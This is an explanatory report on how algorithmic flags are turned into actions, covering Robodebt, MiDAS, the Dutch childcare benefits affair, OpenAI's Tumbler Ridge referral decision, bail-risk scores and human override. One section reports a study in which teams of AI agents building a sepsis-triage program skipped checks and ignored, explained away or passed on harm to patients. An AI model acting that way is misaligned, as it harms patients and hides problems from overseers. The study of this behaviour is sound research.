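The first bracket is the odds before the flag, and the second is the factor by which the flag multiplies them. For the benefits system, the factor is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The table applies this factor to different base rates.

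| Base rate | Precision | Mistaken flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 49% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 18 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 56 |

At a base rate of 0.3%, a flag would have to multiply the odds that a case is positive by about 332 for half of an institution's flags to be correct. If sensitivity stayed at 90%, specificity would have to rise from 95% to more than 99.7%.

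The child-alert system worked at almost exactly this base rate, since about 3 in every 1,000 children entered the separation programme. It suggested an alert for any child at or above the 95th percentile of risk. Its developers reported an AUC of 0.94, but an AUC doesn't measure the error rate at the threshold that local offices used. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report a "detection rate" of 73% at that threshold.

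The 73% figure is the model's sensitivity, meaning the share of separated children it had flagged, not the share of its alerts that were correct. The model had missed roughly one in four of these children. The paper does not report the share of correct alerts (precision), but its other numbers allow an estimate. Among 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated, and the model would flag 219 of them. It would flag 5,000 children in all, so precision would be about 4.4%. Even a perfect model could not have exceeded 6%, because the rule called for 5,000 alerts and only about 300 children would be separated.

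Whether 4.4% is acceptable depends on what an alert leads to. It is nearly 15 times the rate among children in general, which could be useful to an office deciding which families to offer help. It would be a terrible basis for suspecting parents, because more than 95% of the flagged children would not have been separated. By the cost rule, alerts at this precision are worthwhile on average only if missing a child is at least 22 times as bad as flagging one by mistake.

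The AUC compares pairs of children, one later separated and one not, so the rarity of separation does not by itself inflate it, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard claim it did. They also argue that the AUC of 0.94 and the detection rate of 73% conflict, but the two are consistent. If the scores of both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, a model with that AUC that flagged 5% of children would detect about 70% of those later separated. The auditors' practical advice, to show caseworkers the detection rate instead of the AUC, is sounder. It was meant to prevent anyone from neglecting an unflagged child because the model was "94 percent accurate". A caseworker with a flagged child's file would also need the precision.

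The developer of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating, deliberately accepted more mistaken flags to miss fewer patients at risk. Eticas examined 2,874 records from one hospital. The model predicted death for 31.2% of men, while 17.4% of men died in hospital. For women, the figures were 26.2% and 12.3%. Overpredicting kept false negatives to between 5% and 6%. That may be a sensible trade if an alert only means that a nurse checks the patient.

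The trade-off was worse for younger women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, precision was 67.9% for men and 39.3% for women, and the model was also disproportionately likely to miss women who were in danger. Moving the shared threshold cannot fix both problems, because lowering it would catch more of these women but also flag more women by mistake. Eticas recommended recalibrating the scores near the threshold, testing the effect on each group, and warning staff that the system underestimated the risk for younger women.

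### What the label means

Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS each compared two sets of records to find people whose figures did not match, which did not require a model trained on past cases. The serious mistake was that officials took a mismatch to prove more than it did.

The Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt between 2015 and 2019 to find people it had overpaid in social security. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied yearly totals. The scheme spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the government treated the average as proof of a debt.

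Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she has no income. The scheme averages her yearly earnings of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight (an invented rule, simpler than the real one), the scheme calculates that she was overpaid by A$425 a fortnight and bills her for A$5,525. The yearly total and the arithmetic are correct, but the average is only accurate for people with steady earnings, and many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped.

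A royal commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", according to LSJ's *Historic $475m Robodebt settlement to compensate victims for crude and cruel scheme*. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* reports that the class action covered about 450,000 people and that the government dropped A$1.76 billion in debts. The government paid group members about A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The dropped debts and these two amounts total about A$2.35 billion, not counting up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

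SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for the new money, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. They may receive less, because the settlement also had to provide for Omni Bridgeway, the company that funded the case. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) said that the company and the claimants would ask the court how to divide the compensation. Claimants who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but those who asked for an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

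The government withdrew debts because they rested on averaged income, whether or not the person had been overpaid, so none of these figures is an error rate. Michigan is the better case for an official count of mistaken labels.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. MiDAS also averaged income. According to a court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, a lawsuit over the system, it spread a claimant's quarterly earnings across the weeks of the quarter, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. If this produced a discrepancy, MiDAS flagged the claimant for possible misrepresentation and sent a questionnaire. According to a later Sixth Circuit ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers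 led to a finding of fraud.

Fraud requires an overpayment and an intention to deceive. MiDAS could infer the overpayment from an average and the intention from an unanswered letter, although a claimant might not have answered because she had moved house. A discrepancy between two records could therefore lead to an accusation of fraud without anyone having to establish that the claimant had been overpaid or had meant to deceive.

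By the end of 2016, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 22,427 of the cases that MiDAS had flagged. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Most accounts quote this figure. The agency's final results, published in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

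| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If a fraud finding that survived the review counts as correct, the precision was 15% for the computer's own findings and about 30% for all 62,784 cases. Almost 5,000 other cases had already gone through appeals, and the fraud allegations involved 49,910 people in total. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported an early warning from the appeals: judges had upheld only 8% of the misrepresentation findings they heard, although people who appeal are not a random sample of those accused.

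In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. The correct label for these people would have been "overpaid" rather than "fraudulent". In other cases, the wages in the quarterly report were not from the weeks the person had claimed for.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency refunded more than $20.8 million. It also agreed to a $20 million class-action settlement, which received final court approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Only about 3,000 people shared the settlement (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). It was limited to people who had paid money or lost a tax refund without a chance to defend themselves (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of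 people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). The agency had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. In November 2026 it replaced its 14-year-old benefits system with a new one (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026).

### Would an accuracy test have been enough?

Robodebt and MiDAS produced wrong outputs so often that they are poor examples of harm caused by what surrounds a model. In 2022 the computer scientist Deborah Raji and three co-authors argued that critics and policymakers debate how to make AI systems ethical but pay too little attention to whether the systems work or do any good at all. On this view, a basic test of MiDAS's accuracy was more important than a theory of how its scores became labels.

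This is largely right for MiDAS, and a small test would have been enough. If only 15% of the computer's fraud findings were sound, a careful check of 50 random findings would have found about seven or eight sound ones, and very probably fewer than 15. That would have shown that the system was unfit to accuse people of fraud. Robodebt's error was even easier to find, because it only required comparing the averages with a few dozen people's payslips.

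Testing the averaging requires a person's actual earnings in each week or fortnight, which neither system had in the data it used. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on its review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that 72% of the reversals so far involved wages averaged over a quarter. The interim figures covered only cases in which staff had played some part. The US Department of Labor had by then ruled out using such averages to show that someone had worked in a given week. The agency therefore reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to do.

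So in many of those reversals, the agency could not prove its case but had not confirmed the claimant's account either. A test before launch would have faced the same problem. The agency would have had to collect weekly payroll records for a sample of claimants, follow up with employers who didn't respond, and decide how to count cases with no records. That would have been tedious but feasible for a few hundred claimants.

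Intent is harder to test. Payroll files don't show whether a claimant lied or misunderstood a form, so the agency would have needed trained staff to interview people and weigh the evidence without seeing the computer's answer. Treating the agency's own final decisions as the truth would have been easier, but it could have greatly overstated precision. Suppose that MiDAS flags 1,000 people, of whom 150 have committed fraud, and that 700 never return the questionnaire. If the agency records all 700 as fraudulent, a test against its records will show a precision of at least 70%, although the true precision is 15%.

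A developer can make the same mistake with the averages. If the test treats averaged earnings as the true earnings, every discrepancy is genuine by definition and the system looks perfect. An accuracy test could have caught both failures only if someone had first written down what the label meant about a person and then found independent evidence for it. The statements "these two records differ", "this person was overpaid" and "this person lied" each need different evidence, and MiDAS would have scored very differently on each.

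The other two systems would also have passed ordinary tests. The hospital software predicted cost well for both races, and the child-alert model ranked children well by their chance of separation. A tester would have found a problem only after rejecting cost and separation as the things to predict. Comparing predictions with recorded outcomes would not reveal this problem, but the argument by Raji and her co-authors can cover it because they also ask whether a system provides any benefit.

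Robodebt's problems also went beyond accuracy. Suppose a test had found that 80% of the averaged debts were roughly correct. That might have been good enough for a letter asking someone to send in payslips. But a government that demands repayment has to show that each person owes the money, and one in five of these demands would have gone to someone who did not owe it.

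## Routing: how a label becomes an action

The label "high risk" has no effect on a claimant until a person or a program acts on it. Routing rules determine that action, including the default action. The order of the queue determines whose file staff open first, and reviewing capacity is the number of files they can review in a day. An escalation threshold is how serious a case must look before it goes to someone with more power, such as a fraud investigator or the police. Time limits can bind the claimant, who may have two weeks to answer a letter, or the institution, which may have to decide within a month. A recovery procedure allows a wrongly flagged person to regain the money, account or reputation lost because of the flag.

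### Who pays for the wait

The benefits agency in the running example flags 6,700 of its 100,000 claims, and 4,900 of the flagged claims are valid. Suppose it flags them all on one day and its staff can review 100 a day. The claimant in position n then waits

w = n / c

working days, rounded up, where c is the number of reviews per day. The last claimant gets an answer after 67 working days, more than 13 weeks. If staff take the files in random order, the average wait is 34 working days, or nearly seven weeks.

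If payment stops on the day of the flag, people with valid claims go without their benefit for a total of 4,900 × 34 = 166,600 working days. At an invented rate of $200 a week, each misses an average of $1,360 before review, though the agency may later pay it back. The earlier comparison of default actions put a fixed cost of $1,500 on a mistaken suspension, but in practice the cost grows with the queue, because a family that can cover one missed week from savings might be evicted after seven.

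If the agency instead keeps paying until the review, the public bears the cost of the delay, about $2.4 million in payments to the 1,800 ineligible claimants. This gives the agency a reason to hire more reviewers, whereas suspending payments first saves it money on every day of delay, at least until it pays the arrears.

The best order for the queue also depends on the default action. The table compares a random order with the two extremes, in which staff see all the ineligible claims first or all the valid ones first.

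| Order of review | Average wait, valid claims | Unpaid days for valid claimants if payment stops | Average wait, ineligible claims | Paid to ineligible claimants if payment continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34 days | 166,600 | 34 days | $2.4 million |
| Ineligible first | 43 days | 210,700 | 9.5 days | $0.7 million |
| Valid first | 25 days | 122,500 | 58.5 days | $4.2 million |

Reviewing the highest-scoring claims first is right if payments continue during the review. If the agency has already stopped them, and the model ranks claims well, this order makes people with valid claims wait longer than a random order would.

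In most agencies new flags arrive every day. If a flags arrive and staff review c, with a larger than c, the backlog after t days is

B(t) = B(0) + (a − c)t

If an agency flags 110 claimants a day, reviews 100 and starts with no backlog, 2,500 people will be waiting after a working year of 250 days, and a newly flagged claimant will wait 25 working days. Lowering the threshold for a flag increases the number of flags per day, so an agency that sets its threshold without counting its reviewers may not notice that it is also choosing a waiting time.

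A deadline for the agency can limit the harm. If payments resume after ten working days unless a reviewer has found a reason to stop them, the unpaid days for valid claimants in a random queue fall from 166,600 to about 45,700. The agency pays about $1.8 million to ineligible claimants whose files it has not reached, which gives it a reason to reach them sooner. A deadline for the claimant has the opposite effect. In Michigan's MiDAS system, failing to return a questionnaire could lead to a finding of fraud, so the deadline cleared cases quickly without anyone learning whether the claimants had done anything wrong.

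### When to defer to a person

An institution can shorten the queue by letting the computer settle some cases alone. Suppose the model's label has a probability e of being wrong, a mistake costs C and a review costs r. If the reviewer always gets the right answer, the institution should defer to a person when

e × C > r

In other words, it should defer when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of review. Reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong with probability h, the rule becomes

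(e − h) × C > r

The value of h depends partly on how reviewers respond to the scores they see. If they always agree with the model, h equals e and the review adds nothing.

A router that sends staff the predictions the model is least sure of can send them claims that aren't worth reviewing and miss ones that are. Suppose a review costs $30 and the reviewer is always right. One claim has a 40% chance of carrying the wrong label, but a mistake would only waste $20 on a phone call. The expected cost of the error is $8, so the review isn't worth it. Another claim has only a 3% chance of a wrong label, but the label stops a payment, and stopping it by mistake would cost $1,500. The expected cost is $45, so someone should review it.

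AI companies face the same choice when they decide which language model should answer a request. Large models usually cost more to run than small ones, so a company may use a router, often a small model itself, that estimates whether a cheap model would answer well enough. It should use the expensive model when

[q_L(x) − q_S(x)] × v(x) > c_L − c_S

where x is the request, q_L and q_S are the expected quality of the large and small models' answers, c_L and c_S are their costs, and v(x) is the value of a better answer to this particular request. If the company trains its router on ratings of past answers, the router can estimate the difference in quality but may have no information about v.

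A router that judges only difficulty may send a high-stakes question to the weaker model. For example, a user may ask whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The question looks easy, but a wrong answer could put someone in hospital. The same router would spend money on the stronger model for a hard chess puzzle, although nothing depends on the answer. Better training would not fully solve this problem, because the stakes often depend on facts the user has not mentioned, such as kidney disease. The company could add a fixed rule that sends every question about medicines to the stronger model, however simple it looks.

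### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their day-care costs in advance. In 2013 it introduced a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model partly updated itself from experience and that it gave applicants without Dutch citizenship higher scores. A high score sent the application to a civil servant for manual review.

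The tax authority suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected the family, much as HMRC, the UK's tax authority, later stopped child benefit before making enquiries. The review came too late to prevent this first harm. The civil servant also couldn't see what information had produced the score. A reviewer who doesn't know why a family was selected can't check whether the reason was good, and can only search the file for something wrong.

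Parents were no better informed. Officials asked them for more evidence that they were entitled to the money, but consistently refused to tell them which information was wrong or missing.

If the reviewer did find an error, its seriousness hardly affected the consequences. A missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' own contribution was enough for the authority to reclaim all past benefits and stop future ones. Civil servants could also label a parent a fraudster, however small the error.

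If a parent labelled as a fraudster had received more than €10,000 a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the authority added another label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without any checking. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the authority used the €3,000 limit only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

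The limit was hardest on poor families, because the benefit covered up to 96% of childcare costs for those on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes. On a childcare bill of €9,000, a poor family could receive €8,640 and a rich one €2,997. If both made the same mistake, received the fraud label and had to return the year's benefit, only the poor family would owe more than the limit and have to pay at once.

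Amnesty International attributes the scandal partly to the model, but also to harsh laws, rigid readings of them and officials who ignored warnings. Its account is therefore good evidence of what the routing did to families, but not of how many would have avoided harm with a better model or none at all. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent families to review, but families would still have faced a rule that took back everything over a missing signature.

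A later parliamentary inquiry also looked well beyond the algorithm. It found that the state had been blind to what its policies did to people and warned that the same thing could happen again, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

For years parents had no workable way to reverse the decisions against them. In January 2021 the government announced a fixed amount of compensation, and by June 42,000 parents had come forward, of whom 19,000 had received €30,000 or more. But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC that found the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from officials. At €30,000 each, that is at least €600 million. A fixed payment spares families another long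 investigation but makes the government more likely to pay people who were not victims, though such mistakes left no family without income.

### The account OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and wounded 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had banned an account belonging to the shooter in June 2025 but had not told the police.

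In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent the case to human review (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. The company banned the account, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral.

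Press reports describe more disagreement. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), the Wall Street Journal found that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. The Next Web (2026) adds that some of them recommended contacting the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

British Columbia makes the same allegation in a lawsuit it filed in California in September 2026. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that no court has tested it. If the allegation is true, the staff closest to the case saw the danger, but the people who made the decision disagreed with them.

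The word "imminent" probably mattered, because the attack came nearly eight months after the ban. A standard based on imminence works for someone who threatens to act tonight, but it can miss a dangerous person who has no date in mind.

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new protocol.

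Some of these changes came "several months" before the letter. When a threshold changes, cases that staff closed under the old one stay closed unless someone goes back to them. The law professor Robert Diab reports in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that OpenAI agreed in March to review past cases and decide whether to report any of them.

The shooter also got around the ban by using a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting users who returned after a ban, but the company found this account only after the police had released the shooter's name. O'Leary promised to improve that system, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and periodically review the thresholds of the automated detectors.

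OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how a flagged conversation leads to action. Trained staff read the conversation in context and can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate to a more detailed investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal a ban. OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if they might need support. An option between a ban and a call to the police could make it easier to act on worrying but uncertain cases, though a contact chosen by the user may not help if the user is planning an attack.

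### The case for a high threshold

The main argument for a high threshold for reporting users to the police is that an AI company knows very little about them. Diab points out that people ask chatbots for help with crime novels and violent games, or vent their anger. Professional threat assessors also want to know about someone's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, and they still find the task hard. A company that can be punished for failing to report has a strong incentive to report doubtful cases, which the police would then have to sort.

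Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent content a year, and five of the users will go on to attack someone. If the threshold flags four of those five and 5% of the others, the police receive 504 names, and 500 of them are mistakes. Under the earlier rule for setting thresholds, these referrals are worthwhile if missing an attack is more than 125 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, and many people would say it is.

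But a referral prevents an attack only if the police can do something useful with it. If they could stop one attack in ten, the ratio would have to be 1,250 instead of 125. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. The police, however, already knew the shooter. Diab notes that officers had answered several mental-health calls at the home and had seized firearms there, which the lawful owner then petitioned to get back. News of violent chats might have changed what they did next.

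A duty to report users to the police can also harm people the police never visit. If users believe anything they type could reach the police, some will stop discussing difficult feelings with a chatbot. The law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), adds that the same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. OpenAI already scans conversations to enforce its own rules, so a high threshold for referrals limits how much of what the company finds goes to the state but does not stop the monitoring.

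*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), by contrast, supports a law requiring companies to report serious threats. It accepts that a police visit can startle someone who has broken no law and could escalate, and it proposes that experts screen the cases first. It also concedes that such a law might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it is unclear whether harm is imminent. Diab considers having a public body screen reports for the police, but objects that it would have the same fragments of conversation as the company.

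Geist would start by having companies publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of what they pass to the authorities. OpenAI publishes figures of this kind on child exploitation, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. A reporting duty that works for child-abuse images may not work for violent conversations, because the images are themselves evidence of a crime, while deciding whether to report a conversation usually requires a prediction.

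Canada may soon have a public standard for when services should notify police. The government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, and its measures for chatbots include crisis-intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP, the national police (Government of Canada, *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*). British Columbia's attorney general has also asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

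The shooter's conversations remain secret. Weichel reports that OpenAI refused to give them to the province, and that it has asked an American court to dismiss dozens of earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. In October the company also went to court in British Columbia to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Without the conversations, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's threshold was too high or whether the company misapplied it.

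### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Routing can also go wrong when no label or threshold is in dispute. In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's AI model Claude received worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs, one of them in the routing. From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts.

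At first, the bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, which unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. It affected a much smaller share on platforms run by other companies, with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's.

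The share of people affected was far larger than the share of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If each message has an independent 0.8% chance of going astray, the probability that at least one of n messages does so is

1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ

which reaches 30% after 45 messages. In practice the errors were not independent. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the exchange were likely to follow it there. This "sticky" routing concentrated the bad answers on some users while others noticed nothing, so an average across all requests would have hidden how badly the first group fared.

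Anthropic tested its models with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, but these did not detect the decline. This was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may miss it. The evaluations were also noisy, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

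Anthropic finished correcting the routing on its own platforms and Google's by 16 September. It also promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. A test on a correctly configured server can confirm that the model works, but it can't detect requests that never reach that server. Anthropic reports how often requests were misrouted but not how much worse the answers were, so the amount of harm can't be calculated from its figures.

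### Hand-offs between AI agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out tasks. Each hand-off between agents is a routing decision, and a problem can be missed if neither agent's task covers it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Each team had one agent as project manager and eight as programmers, and all the models came from Anthropic.

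In one task the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required a sensitivity of at least 95% and an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the test set of 100 patients, so the agents had to choose which one to miss. Catching 95% of the 28 patients with sepsis meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, so the average could not be lower than $1,445.

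Teams gave up more sensitivity than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about 5 points for Opus 4.1, and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender and had to weigh page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from one test of a team.

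Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. The manager split the program into eight modules and gave one to each programming agent. After finishing its own module, an agent often did not run the whole program on patient data, so it never saw the missed cases. Agents that did see them were less likely to try to fix the problem than an agent working alone, and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

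The researchers had another language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents had a sensitivity 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

That analysis can't prove that the missing checks caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign the checks at random. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation was weaker for the recommender, where missing checks consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

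The experiments on remedies are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the team's structure themselves. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole program. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

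The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a designated safety lead. The specification seems to have made the agents' choices more cautious without making them check more. The lead mainly restored the checking and fixing. In other tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect with Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

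Higher sensitivity is not always better, since a program that treats everyone reaches 100%. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard, which shows whether a team behaves differently but not whether the team or the single agent strikes the right balance for patients. They also tested only Claude models. Still, the result suggests that adding reviewers does little if none of them is in charge of the outcome. In the programming tasks, the safety lead could change any agent's files, so it did not have to persuade another agent to make the repair.

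## What human reviewers do with an algorithm's output

Institutions that act on algorithmic scores usually let a person overrule the algorithm, and they present this review as the main protection against its mistakes. How well the review works depends on the cases in which the reviewer overrules the algorithm.

Reviewers over-rely on an algorithm when they accept wrong output and under-rely on it when they reject correct output. Institutions hope for selective override, in which reviewers reject the output mainly when it is wrong.

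*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research on two failures, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias leads people to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion leads people to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, sometimes even when they know it is still more accurate than they are. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as identifying a fault in an aircraft, and algorithm aversion in predictions of human behavior.

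Under-reliance can make a tool useless. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for matching jobseekers with employment programmes but largely ignored it.

### Why review can lower accuracy

Suppose there are two possible labels and a model picks the right one with probability a. A reviewer overrides a share w of the model's wrong labels and a share r of its right ones. The accuracy of the final labels is

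A = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

Review therefore raises accuracy only if

w / r > a / (1 − a)

If the model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer's overrides reduce errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong label as a right one. At 99% accuracy, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

In this example, a model labels 900 of 1,000 benefit claims correctly. A caseworker has spoken to the claimants and has information the model lacks. The table compares two ways she could use this information.

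| | Wrong labels overridden | Right labels overridden | Correct labels after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides whenever she has doubts | 40 | 90 | 850 |
| Overrides only on strong evidence | 25 | 5 | 920 |

The reviewer's doubts are informative, since about 31% of the labels she doubts are wrong, compared with 10% of all labels. But most of the labels she doubts are right, so overriding all of them lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%. Overriding them could still reduce harm if each error she removes is more than 2.25 times as bad as each one she adds.

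The accuracy of the final labels depends on how accurate the caseworker and the model are separately, whether they make mistakes in the same cases, and whose answer she chooses when they disagree. If the model is right in 90% of cases and she is right in 85% when working alone, the final labels could be anywhere from 75% to 100% correct.

### Kentucky's bail judges

Kentucky has scored defendants awaiting trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the checklist the state introduced in March 2011. The checklist added 7 points if the defendant already had a case pending, for example, and 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges heard the risk level but not the score.

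In June 2011 a new law left the risk score unchanged but recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a deposit required to leave jail before trial. About 90% of cases qualified for the recommendation, but before the law judges had waived money bail in only 32% of them.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change in the law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Before the law, defendants just below the high-risk cut-off were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it, because the risk label and some defendants' criminal records changed at the cut-off. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is large relative to the 16% of defendants just above the cut-off who avoided money bail. After allowing for judges who had not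 looked at the risk levels before the law, Albright estimates that the recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in these borderline cases.

Albright argues that the recommendation influenced judges by protecting them from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. A recommendation can therefore change a reviewer's decision without giving her any new information about the case.

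Judges rejected most recommendations to waive money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge waived it for only 37% of them. The share of these defendants released before trial rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. More defendants were released than had money bail waived because some could pay. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by early 2016 and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

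Overrides also differed by race. In a 2019 study of Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to reject the recommendation and set cash bail when a moderate-risk defendant was Black. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often. The rule was the same for everyone, but it widened the racial gap in bail decisions because judges applied it unequally.

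### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s Virginia's courts began to use a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison by recommending other sentences for them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just above and just below the cut-off for this recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the people who received it.

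Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the state introduced the score. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, so total incarceration for nonviolent offences hardly changed. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, which it should have done if the scores had helped judges pick out the most dangerous offenders. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

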